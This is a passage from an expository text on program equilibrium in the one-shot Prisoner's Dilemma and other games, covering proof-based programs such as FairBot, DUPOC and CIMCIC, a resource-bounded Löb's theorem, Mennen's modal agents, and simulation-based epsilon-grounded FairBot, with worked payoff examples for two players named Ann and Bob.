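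A limited version of FairBot does exist. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) proves a form of Löb's theorem that takes the length of proofs into account. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k above some threshold, p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Suppose also that f(k) grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of k. Then the system proves p[k] for every k above a second threshold.

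The limited version of FairBot is DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". DUPOC(k) searches every text of up to k characters for a proof that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. To apply the theorem to two copies of DUPOC(k), let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so p[k] is true. The theorem then implies that p[k] is provable for every large enough k.

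The proof must also be short enough for DUPOC(k) to find. A single proof covers all large values of k, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k requires writing k down, which takes roughly log k digits. For large k, the whole proof is therefore much shorter than k characters. But the theorem doesn't establish how large k must be, and Critch and colleagues list calculating actual proof lengths as an open problem.

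Most people who see DUPOC for the first time expect it to defect against itself. Critch and colleagues presented the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% predicted that the search would end without finding a proof. The most common argument was that one DUPOC would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on, making the proof infinitely long. The self-referring sentence Ψ avoids this regress.

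CUPOD, or "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", is the mirror image of DUPOC. It defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. A very small limit on proof length can make it easy to exploit. For example, CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because ten characters aren't enough to prove that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

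Two CUPODs with a large limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems the more generous program. It cooperates by default and never exploits anyone, since it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. The theorem applies as before, but the self-fulfilling statement is now "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". The program that defects by default, by contrast, cooperates with its copy.

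Critch and colleagues think that human institutions may show a similar pattern. Suppose two companies inspect each other thoroughly and sign a statement that both will cooperate. If each company's internal rules make it cooperate once it has good evidence that the other will, the statement can serve as that evidence and so make itself true, even though it is not a contract and does not enforce anything. But companies that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a betrayal could start to defect if they became transparent. This is an analogy, and the theorem applies only to agents that can represent numbers, computations and their own derivations.

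A DUPOC cooperates with many programs besides other DUPOCs. Roughly, it cooperates with any program that always cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. However, if Ann submits a program that always cooperates, and its code is too tangled for Bob's DUPOC to prove this within its limit, Bob's program defects and Ann gets 0.

Speed is another obstacle. A blind search would take far too long, because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length. But the theorem holds for any search order, and two programs that both check the right proof first finish at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a DUPOC with a well-guided search could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary home computer, and they leave building one as an open problem.

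### Programs that prove conditionals

DUPOC requires a proof that the opponent cooperates. CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") requires only a proof of the weaker statement "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". No opponent can exploit CIMCIC, because it cooperates only when it has proved this statement, and its cooperation then implies the opponent's.

Critch and colleagues prove that two CIMCICs cooperate with each other for large k, though they might seem likely to reach a standoff, each ready to cooperate if the other will. A few more lines turn a short proof that both cooperate into a proof that if one cooperates, so does the other. Each CIMCIC cooperates when it finds such a proof. So the statement that both cooperate is self-fulfilling, and the bounded theorem applies. CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC.

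The companion program DIMCID, "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection", is meant to defect only when cooperating would let the opponent exploit it. Duclaux and colleagues show that, for large k, it defects against every program. Their result corrects Critch and colleagues, who set DIMCID's match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

The reason is that in formal logic, "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is true whenever "I cooperate" is false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore gives a proof of the whole conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. Because "DIMCID defects" is self-fulfilling in this way, the bounded theorem shows that it is provable for large k, whatever the opponent's code. This also settles another of the ten open problems by showing that DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other. The same argument does not apply to CIMCIC,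 because a proof that it defects would make it cooperate, and a sound system cannot contain such a proof.

Three specialists in the subject got an easy exercise wrong, which supports their claim that people cannot reliably predict these matches by reading the code.

### Exchanging cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues also left open what happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), but they conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, written (D, C). The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't cooperate while CUPOD defects. This argument is incomplete because exchanging C and D in a program's code doesn't exchange them inside the proof system. A proof about defection might be longer than the matching proof about cooperation, so that one search succeeds and the other fails.

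Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a valid proof then gives another valid proof of exactly the same length. The outcome of the match follows in four steps:

1. Exchange C and D everywhere in DUPOC's code, including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CUPOD. The same exchange turns CUPOD into DUPOC.
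2. A search for a statement succeeds exactly when a search for the exchanged statement succeeds with the same limit. So if both programs in a match undergo the exchange, both of their actions change to the opposite.
3. When DUPOC meets CUPOD, exchanging both programs produces the same match with the seats reversed. CUPOD's action must therefore be the opposite of DUPOC's, so exactly one of them cooperates.
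4. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so the one that cooperates is CUPOD.

This holds for every k. If Ann submits DUPOC and Bob submits CUPOD, Ann gets 5 and Bob gets 0. If they swap programs, their payoffs swap too. The proof does not cover systems that treat the two actions differently, but the symmetric system is a reasonable choice because a program's reasoning should not depend on how the actions are labeled.

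Duclaux and colleagues checked this result and the others in their paper in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a formal proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the verification doesn't depend on who wrote them. A sceptical reader needs to examine the ten definitions the results rest on, and to trust Lean and the underlying library of logic.

### When a search fails

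When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Both statements are true, but both searches fail. Each program takes its action only because its own search found nothing, so to prove what CUPOD will do, DUPOC would have to prove within k characters that another search with a limit of k characters fails.

Such a proof does not always exist. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. So the search fails and the program defects. If a proof that the program defects because its search fails fit within k characters, the search would have found it. Proving that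 a search fails can therefore take more characters than the search allows.

How many more is unknown and depends on what Duclaux and colleagues call the *bounded consistency problem*. For each number n, the proof system can prove that none of its proofs of at most n characters ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many texts to check. The problem is to find how long the shortest proof of this fact must be. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε characters for some positive ε. This does not rule out a proof of about n characters, and as far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has settled whether one exists.

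PrudentBot is where this matters most. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited proof search exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that makes both checks with the same limit k. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. But to cooperate with DUPOC, it must prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, and therefore that DUPOC's search fails. In the unlimited version, moving to PA+1 solved this problem by adding the consistency of PA as an axiom. A program with limited searches can only raise the limit. The outcomes of several matches therefore remain undecided:

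| Bounded PrudentBot against | If the proof of failure fits within k | If it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | both cooperate | both defect |
| CIMCIC | both cooperate | both defect |
| Its own copy | both cooperate | both defect |

Nobody yet knows whether bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself, though self-cooperation was a main goal of the unlimited version's design. The outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC, another of the ten open problems, is unknown for the same reason.

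This difficulty doesn't arise when DUPOC plays against itself, because the proof of mutual cooperation never has to show that a search fails. So the programs whose cooperation is secure are the simpler ones, which also cooperate with CooperateBot.

### The payoffs never appear in the code

Duclaux and colleagues mention that these programs make no reference to payoffs. FairBot's code contains the names of two actions and a search for proofs, and Löb's theorem doesn't involve payoffs either. The asymmetry between Ann and Bob therefore has no effect on the match. Two FairBots cooperate and receive payoffs of (4, 2).

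The two FairBots would still cooperate if mutual cooperation gave Bob 4.9 or 1.1 instead of 2. They would cooperate even if it gave him 0.5, which is less than he gets from mutual defection, although the game would then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma and Bob would do better to submit DefectBot. The payoffs matter only for choosing the programs and for checking whether that choice is an equilibrium.

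Bob might prefer the arrangement in which Ann always cooperates and he defects a quarter of the time, which gives (3, 2.75). Suppose he submits a program that looks for a proof that Ann's program cooperates and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability ¾. If Ann has submitted FairBot, her program looks for a proof that his cooperates. No such proof exists, because his program would sometimes defect, so hers defects. His program then finds no proof that hers cooperates, so it defects too, and each player gets 1.

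Against Ann's FairBot, Bob can get 2 by submitting a program that provably cooperates and at most 1 otherwise, so he has a good reason to cooperate. The result is (4, 2) because FairBot's designer wrote "cooperate" into the code, not because the program compares Bob's interests with Ann's. In a game with several cooperative outcomes, the designer would first have to decide which one to write.

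## Proof-based programs in games without one obvious cooperative outcome

FairBot and PrudentBot have natural counterparts in every finite game, but Barasz and colleagues noted that pairing two such programs only turns the game into a coordination or bargaining problem, which their theory does not help to resolve. They left this problem open. Alex Mennen later took it up in an informal write-up, extending proof-based programs to arbitrary finite games and asking which outcomes they can sustain.

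### Modal agents and rank

Mennen's results are about *modal agents*, a class that Barasz and colleagues defined. A modal agent's action depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's actions against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. An agent's *rank* is the number of layers of simpler agents it relies on. An agent of rank 0, such as FairBot, considers only how the opponent treats it. An agent of rank k may also consider how the opponent treats agents of lower rank. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it checks what the opponent does against DefectBot.

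CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because its choice depends on the other program's text. A modal agent must treat two programs alike if they provably behave the same way in every match.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one logical formula is enough to define a modal agent, which cooperates if the formula is true and defects if it is false. Mennen's general version has one formula for each available action, and exactly one of them must provably hold. The agent must also know which player it is acting for, since the players may have different actions.

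Van der Hoek and colleagues found that programs whose actions depend on each other can have several coherent outcomes or none. Two modal agents always have exactly one, because their conditions concern what is provable. A calculation in stages finds it:

1. At stage 0, count every statement of the form "PA proves φ" as true.
2. At each later stage, count "PA proves φ" as true if φ held at every earlier stage.
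3. Continue until both agents' actions stop changing. Those are their actions in the match.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 because everything counts as provable there. DefectBot defects at stage 0, so from stage 1 onwards "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" counts as false and FairBot defects. Against its own copy, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 and therefore at every later stage. Stage 0 describes what the agents would do if PA were inconsistent. Assuming PA is consistent, stage 0 doesn't affect the payoffs, but some of Mennen's agents use it to carry information.

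Each agent's action eventually stops changing, because it depends on only finitely many statements of the form "PA proves φ". As the stages advance, each of these statements can change from true to false but never back.

### Matching pennies has no equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of the ordinary game is for both players to choose by tossing a fair coin.

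Mennen proved that the game has no equilibrium when the players submit deterministic modal agents, even if they choose the agents at random. Suppose player 2 tosses a coin to decide between a program that always plays heads and one that always plays tails. Player 1 can submit a program that plays heads if it proves that the opponent plays heads, and otherwise plays tails. This program always wins because it reads whichever program the coin toss selected.

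A more elaborate mixture doesn't help player 2. Player 1 can write a program that, at each stage, plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's action at the previous stage. Every modal agent eventually settles on one action, so this program eventually beats it. The program is not a modal agent, because it never stops adjusting, but a version that stops after some stage N is. For any finite collection of modal agents, this version beats all of them if N is large enough.

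There are only countably many modal agents, so however a player randomizes among them, some finite collection will account for any desired share of the probability below 100%. Whatever one player does, the other can therefore win with probability as close to 1 as they like. An equilibrium would require both players to win with probability 1, which is impossible.

Ann and Bob's game does not have this problem, since two DefectBots are always an equilibrium there. But the proof shows that when programs are deterministic, an equilibrium of the base game can disappear if it depends on unpredictability.

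### Taking turns at exploitation

Mennen's next example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting the other player pays 10, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0. Two PrudentBots still form an equilibrium, in which each player gets 2. If each player instead cooperates independently with probability 4/7, each player's expected payoff is 23/7, or about 3.29. The best equal outcome is an average of 5 each, which requires one player to exploit the other in every match, with each equally likely to be the exploiter.

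Modal agents can arrange this without a shared coin. Player 1 chooses at random between two programs, X₁ and X₂, and player 2 between Y₁ and Y₂:

- X₁ cooperates at stage 0 and X₂ defects at stage 0. Both end up doing the opposite of what the opponent does.
- Y₁ ends up copying the opponent's action at stage 0, and Y₂ ends up doing the opposite of it.

| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | player 1 exploits player 2 | player 2 exploits player 1 |
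| **X₂** | player 2 exploits player 1 | player 1 exploits player 2 |

The stage-0 action signals to the other program which version it is playing against, without affecting the payoffs. Mennen showed that players can use longer signals of this kind to reproduce any joint distribution over their actions in any game. Player 1 draws an outcome at random from the desired distribution and submits a program whose early stages encode the other players' actions in that outcome.

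These four programs are not in equilibrium, however. Player 2 can submit DefectBot, which exploits both X₁ and X₂ and earns 10 every time.

To remedy this, Mennen creates a version of each program for every level n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program at level n makes extra checks on the opponent. For example, Y₂ at level n cooperates only if it proves that Y₁ would exploit the same opponent at every level below n. To exploit Y₂ at a high level, a player must therefore submit a program that Y₁ exploits at all lower levels. Each player picks each of their two programs at level n with probability 0.9ⁿ/20. DefectBot now exploits only the two level-0 programs, which player 1 picks one time in ten, so it earns 1.9 on average. Mennen finds that no other deviation earns more than 5 either, although he works out only one case in full.

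The checks also refer to what other programs do against the opponent, which the definition of a modal agent doesn't directly allow. However, Barasz and colleagues proved that every such program has an equivalent modal agent.

The rank of these programs grows with their level, and Mennen proved that this is unavoidable. In his example, a player can average more than 2 in equilibrium only by using agents of unboundedly high rank. Suppose player 1 averages more than 2 in an equilibrium but its agents have a highest rank, and let X be an agent of that rank. X must earn more than 2 on average, so it must exploit some program Y that player 2 sometimes uses. Player 2 could replace Y with a program that recognises X by its behaviour in test matches, defects against X, and otherwise almost always acts like Y. None of player 1's programs would punish the change, because an agent tests its opponent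 only against agents of lower rank, so none of them tests against X. Player 2 would then get at least 1 against X instead of 0, so Y was not a best choice.

Programs that compare source code can reach the same payoff of 5 each much more simply, since the jointly controlled lottery of Kalai and colleagues needs only two versions of each player's program. Modal agents need an infinite hierarchy because they can identify an opponent only by its behaviour. This lets FairBot cooperate with a differently written FairBot, but it also makes it harder to determine exactly which program the opponent is.

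### Agents that randomise their actions

Mennen then considered modal agents that can randomise during the match. They can test inequalities such as "the opponent cooperates with probability at least 5/7" and respond with a random choice. All the probabilities must be *algebraic* (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients) so that arithmetic can settle every comparison.

With such agents, every finite game whose payoffs are also algebraic has an equilibrium. Each player submits an agent that plays their part in a Nash equilibrium of the base game and ignores the opponent. In matching pennies, each agent tosses a fair coin. Reading the opponent's code no longer helps, because it reveals the probability but not the result of the toss.

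A more useful theorem concerns equilibria that are wasteful, such as mutual defection. Suppose some combination of independent strategies is better for everyone. Each player can then submit an agent that works as follows:

1. Look for a proof that every other player's agent will play its part in the better combination. If there is one, play your own part.
2. Otherwise, act as in the original equilibrium.

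By Löb's theorem, all the agents find their proofs. If one player deviates, the others return to the original equilibrium, where deviating brings no benefit. The construction still takes the better combination as given, and all the players must assume the same one.

Independent strategies are not always enough to reach the frontier. In the example with turns at exploitation, every outcome on the frontier has payoffs that add up to 10, so one player must exploit the other in every match. If an agent randomises its action, there is some chance that this won't happen. Agents of bounded rank therefore still cannot reach the frontier in equilibrium.

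Mennen ended with two open questions about agents that can randomise:

- With agents of bounded rank, does randomising over which agent to submit ever produce equilibrium payoffs that the players could not get in equilibrium by submitting fixed agents?
- Does every game have an equilibrium on the Pareto frontier?

He had hoped the answer to the second question would show whether modal agents are a good model of coordination or a trick that works only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By the end he thought that such an equilibrium might well always exist but sometimes require unbounded rank, and was unsure how to interpret that. Nobody seems to have answered either question since.

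### Why researchers moved on

According to a reply to Mennen, researchers were increasingly giving up this framework in favour of *logical inductors*, partly because of difficulties like the ones he had found. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, so it can estimate what a program will do without fully analysing it. A commenter on *Modal combat*, Arbital's introduction to the subject, explained the change in more detail. The commenter had come to doubt that modal agents have any deeply useful notion of optimal play, and found provability logic more restrictive than logical inductors. The commenter added that modal agents by then served mainly to illustrate basic concepts and were no longer essential to research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had held the 2013 workshop where the project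 began.

Two mathematical results from Barasz and colleagues support the doubt about optimality. First, if two modal agents ever behave differently against some modal agent, then a third cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Second, they described a series of increasingly slow FairBots, each of which relies on a stronger assumption about the consistency of PA, and showed that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not achieve mutual cooperation with any sufficiently slow FairBot in the series.

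*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses FairBot, a proof-based program, and Löb's theorem to derive a program equilibrium, but only for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is one obvious cooperative outcome.

### Ann and Bob with fixed targets

The programs in the rest of this section are invented examples for Ann and Bob's game, and the calculations do not come from a published source. The programs use the first step of Mennen's construction, with defection as the fallback.

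Suppose Ann and Bob each aim for a payoff of 20/7, which they get if Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates with probability 5/7. Ann's program cooperates if it proves that Bob's program cooperates with probability 5/7. Bob's program cooperates with probability 5/7 if it proves that Ann's program always cooperates. Each program defects if it finds no proof.

Let A be "Ann's program always cooperates" and B be "Bob's program cooperates with probability 5/7". PA can prove □B → A and □A → B from the two programs' code. The proof that two different FairBots cooperate starts with these same two lines, and the rest of it applies here unchanged. Both programs' proof searches therefore succeed, and each player gets 20/7. A player who submits a different program gets either 20/7 or, if the opponent's program defects, at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

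Programs that search for proofs of limited length can also cooperate when outcomes are partly random. Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If the search limit is large enough, two copies with q = 0.9 both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

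Now suppose Ann aims for (4, 2) and Bob for (20/7, 20/7). Ann's program cooperates only if it can prove that Bob's always cooperates. No such proof exists, because Bob's program either defects or cooperates with probability 5/7. Ann's program therefore defects, Bob's finds no proof that hers cooperates, and each player gets 1. Two CliqueBots with different targets would also get 1 each. Using proofs instead of comparing text lets programs cooperate when their code is written differently, but it doesn't help when they aim for different outcomes.

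The programs can fail even when both players are generous. Suppose Ann aims for 20/7 each and Bob aims for (4, 2). Each has chosen the outcome the other prefers. Ann's program looks for a proof that Bob's program cooperates with probability exactly 5/7. Bob's program would always cooperate if hers did, which would be better for Ann, but it doesn't match the probability her program requires, so both programs defect.

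### Accepting more than one outcome

Ann can prevent that last failure by changing "exactly 5/7" to "at least 5/7". The programs then reach (4, 2). More generally, let Ann's program cooperate if it proves that Bob's cooperates with probability at least a, and let Bob's cooperate with probability b if it proves that Ann's always cooperates. The result depends on the two numbers:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
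| b is at least a | 4b | 5 − 3b |
| b is less than a | 1 | 1 |

Ann's flexibility makes agreement more likely, but Bob's number determines which acceptable outcome they reach. If he expects her to accept ½, he will choose b = ½, which gives her 2 and him 3.5. If he expects her to insist on 1, he will choose b = 1, which gives her 4 and him 2. Every pair with a = b between ¼ and 1 is an equilibrium, so the players now have to coordinate on a threshold instead of a target.

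*Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea of accepting a set of outcomes by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes that player does not consider exploitative. When two players' fair sets share several outcomes, the players still need a way to choose among them. A program could try them in order of preference, starting with its designer's favourite.

Suppose Ann and Bob both accept two outcomes. In one, Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates with probability ¾, which gives (3, 2.75). In the other they exchange roles, which gives (4.25, 1.5). Each player's program first checks whether the opponent's always cooperates, and if so cooperates with probability ¾. If that check fails, it looks for a proof that the opponent's cooperates with probability ¾, and if it finds one, always cooperates. Otherwise it defects. The stages run as follows:

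| Stage | Ann's program | Bob's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates with probability ¾ | cooperates with probability ¾ |
| 1 | always cooperates | always cooperates |
| 2 and later | defects | defects |

Neither program takes the same action at stages 0 and 1, so at stage 2 no check succeeds and both defect. Each player gets 1, although both would have accepted either outcome.

A stronger proof system would not help, because the two programs are identical except that Ann and Bob have swapped places. The programs must therefore take the same action, but both acceptable outcomes require the players to act differently. Ann's and Bob's unequal payoffs can't make the programs act differently because they appear nowhere in the code. If both programs check for (4.25, 1.5) first, they reach it at stage 0 and stay there. But then the players must agree on which outcome to check for first, and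 Bob would prefer the other one.

When proof searches are limited, even designing a program that works through a list of outcomes is an open problem. Critch and colleagues pose this problem for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Their proposed program, CDEBot, would aim first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and would encroach if both fail. Its search for a proof of mutual defection has to depend on the failure of its search for a proof of mutual cooperation, and they do not see how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem to a search with that dependence.

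Another approach lets something outside the programs choose the outcome. The *cooperative oracles introduction* considers programs that consult a shared *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. If each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma matches the other's probability of cooperating, any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. A cooperative oracle would select 1, where both always cooperate, because that is better for both. Scott Garrabrant, who began this work with three colleagues, later said he did not plan to return to it. *Distributed Cooperation* continues the work with a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in games with any number of players. But (3, 2.75) and (4.25, 1.5) are both on Ann and Bob's Pareto frontier, so Pareto optimality alone is not enough to choose between them.

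## Programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. This requires no proofs, so it works even when the opponent's code is too complex to reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will output, but anyone who has the network can run it.

The obvious program runs the opponent's code and copies the action it returns. If Ann submitted this program first and Bob could read it before choosing his own, he would submit one that cooperates. But two copies of Ann's program would run each other forever.

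### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke this loop with a program now known as epsilon-grounded FairBot:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without running the opponent's program.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy the action it returns.

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit it. Each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chance of at least n nested runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This chance shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Adding up these chances for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of nested runs:

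(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.01, that is 99 runs. The last run in the chain cooperates outright, the run before it copies that action, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate, however small ε is. The players can use different values of ε, and one value can be 0 if the other is not.

The program resembles *tit for tat*, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here a simulation within a single match takes the place of the previous round.

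In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) objected that long chains of simulations waste computation, whereas a proof of mutual cooperation takes the same time whatever ε is. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could skip most of the chain by detecting that each run only passes on the action returned by the run below it, and return "cooperate" at once.

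### How large epsilon can be

A larger ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. To find how large ε can be, take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either takes 1 point or gives the other player 3. A player gets 4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

Suppose one player submits epsilon-grounded FairBot and the other submits some program that cooperates with it with probability q. Epsilon-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The second player takes 1 point with probability 1 − q and receives 3 points whenever epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates, so the expected payoff is

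(1 − q) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, the expected payoff rises with q, so the best response is to cooperate every time and get 3. If ε is above 2/3, the best response is to defect every time. Two copies of the program are therefore an equilibrium for any positive ε up to 2/3.

DefectBot still gains a little, because epsilon-grounded FairBot has probability ε of cooperating with it. With ε = 0.01, DefectBot gets 1.03 on average and its opponent gets 0.99. FairBot, the version that searches for proofs, never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

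*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates with that probability plus ε. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still receives full cooperation. Against epsilon-grounded FairBot, by contrast, any reduction in an agent's probability of cooperating also reduces FairBot's.

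Like FairBot, epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that this may be less of a mistake than it looks. A player could choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and further programs that each test the opponent against the previous one. A program that meets this player's CooperateBot can't tell whether the match is real or one of those tests, so defecting may leave it worse off. Filan replied that an agent should still be able to check whether its own defection would change the opponent's action. That requires two simulations, and if each of those starts two more, the number of simulations grows exponentially.

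### Bob's temptation

The bound of 2/3 depends on the payoffs, and for Bob no value of ε is small enough. The calculations for Ann and Bob from here on are not from a published source.

Suppose Ann submits epsilon-grounded FairBot with ε close to 0, and Bob's program cooperates with probability q. Ann's program then cooperates with probability close to q, because it copies a simulated run of Bob's. The simulated run and the real run use separate random numbers, so Bob's program may cooperate in one and defect in the other. Cooper and colleagues make this explicit when the programs have no shared source of randomness: each has its own random sequence, and a simulated program uses numbers from the sequence of the program that runs it. The two players' actions are therefore independent, and the expected payoff from cooperating with probability q is

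q²R + q(1 − q)(S + T) + (1 − q)²P.

Suppose a player who has been cooperating fully starts to defect with a small probability d. With probability about d, the player defects alone and gains T − R. With about the same probability, the player's simulated run defects but its real run cooperates, so the opponent defects and the player loses R − S. Defecting occasionally therefore raises the player's expected payoff if T − R is greater than R − S, which is the same as S + T being greater than 2R. When ε is close to 0, full cooperation is the best reply in any Prisoner's Dilemma where 2R is at least S + T.

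| | 2R | S + T | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either player, with payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 4 | always cooperate |
| Ann | 8 | 5 | always cooperate |
| Bob | 4 | 5 | cooperate with probability 3/4 |

Bob's expected payoff is 1 + 3q − 2q², which is highest at q = 3/4, where he gets 2.125 instead of the 2 he would get from full cooperation. Ann gets 3.25 instead of 4, so she loses six times as much as Bob gains. The outcome is also inefficient, because if Ann always cooperated and Bob cooperated with probability 13/16, she would still get 3.25 and he would get about 2.56. A larger ε doesn't help, because Ann's program would then respond to even fewer of Bob's defections.

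In a symmetric game, this problem arises only when S + T is greater than 2R, in which case both players would do better by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom than by cooperating. In Ann and Bob's game, no such coin toss would be better for both of them. Mutual cooperation is on the Pareto frontier, but it still isn't an equilibrium between two of these programs, because Bob's share of the gains is small.

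Bob's reply is not part of an equilibrium either. If his program cooperates with probability 3/4 whatever Ann's does, she can submit DefectBot and get 4, leaving him with 0.25. He might try to protect himself by simulating her program first and cooperating with probability 3/4 only if it cooperates. But her program would also simulate his, so each level of simulation would multiply the chance of cooperation by about 3/4. With ε = 0.01, Bob's program would cooperate only about 3% of the time.

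### Meeting programs that search for proofs

Ann can remove Bob's temptation by submitting FairBot, which cooperates only if it has a proof that Bob's program cooperates. Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility shows that FairBot would find such a proof if Bob submits epsilon-grounded FairBot. Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with epsilon-grounded FairBot" and E the statement "epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". As before, □E means that Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves E.

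1. □E → F. (FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does.)
2. F → E. (Epsilon-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.)
3. □E → E. (This combines lines 1 and 2.)
4. E. (This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.)

FairBot therefore finds a proof of E, and both programs cooperate. The proof can be carried out in PA despite the random choice because the note treats random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when its first three random bits are all 0, and the proof covers that case and the others separately.

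CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against epsilon-grounded FairBot, this implication follows directly from FairBot's code, as in line 2, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

Cooperation with PrudentBot is harder to achieve because PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and epsilon-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld relaxes this check to require a proof only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. PrudentBot's original check is equivalent to θ = 1, so epsilon-grounded FairBot fails it for any positive ε.

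In the symmetric game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, any pairing of FairBot, CIMCIC, the relaxed PrudentBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot leads to mutual cooperation and is an equilibrium, provided that ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε. The proof-searching programs here have no limit on proof length. This theorem supports the claim that these programs are more robust than CliqueBot, but "robust" has no formal definition in this literature. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw his poster at a conference found this strange.

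Only half of the theorem carries over to Ann and Bob. The programs still cooperate, since their code doesn't refer to payoffs, but whether they are in equilibrium depends on who submits which:

- If Ann submits FairBot and Bob submits epsilon-grounded FairBot, they are in equilibrium at (4, 2) as long as ε is at most 3/4. Bob gets at most 1 if his program doesn't provably cooperate. Ann's expected payoff is 1 + 4ε + (3 − 4ε)q, so full cooperation is a best reply for her.
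- If they exchange programs, both still cooperate, but Bob can gain by switching to a program that cooperates with probability 3/4.

### From repeated games to programs

Epsilon-grounded FairBot has two parts, an opening move and a response to the opponent's simulated action. Oesterheld generalised it by allowing any opening move and any response, which turns many strategies for a repeated game into programs for the one-shot game. Each program inherits properties of its strategy, including how exploitable it is.

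The strategy may depend only on the opponent's last action. This excludes strategies such as "win-stay, lose-switch", which repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. It also means that Ann can't use a harsher strategy to deter Bob, because her program responds to one simulated action and already defects whenever that action is a defection.

With three players the method can fail altogether. Suppose each program stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Let h be the probability that a run halts. A run halts if it stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

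h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below ½, the halting probability is at most the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the program halts at most one time in nine.

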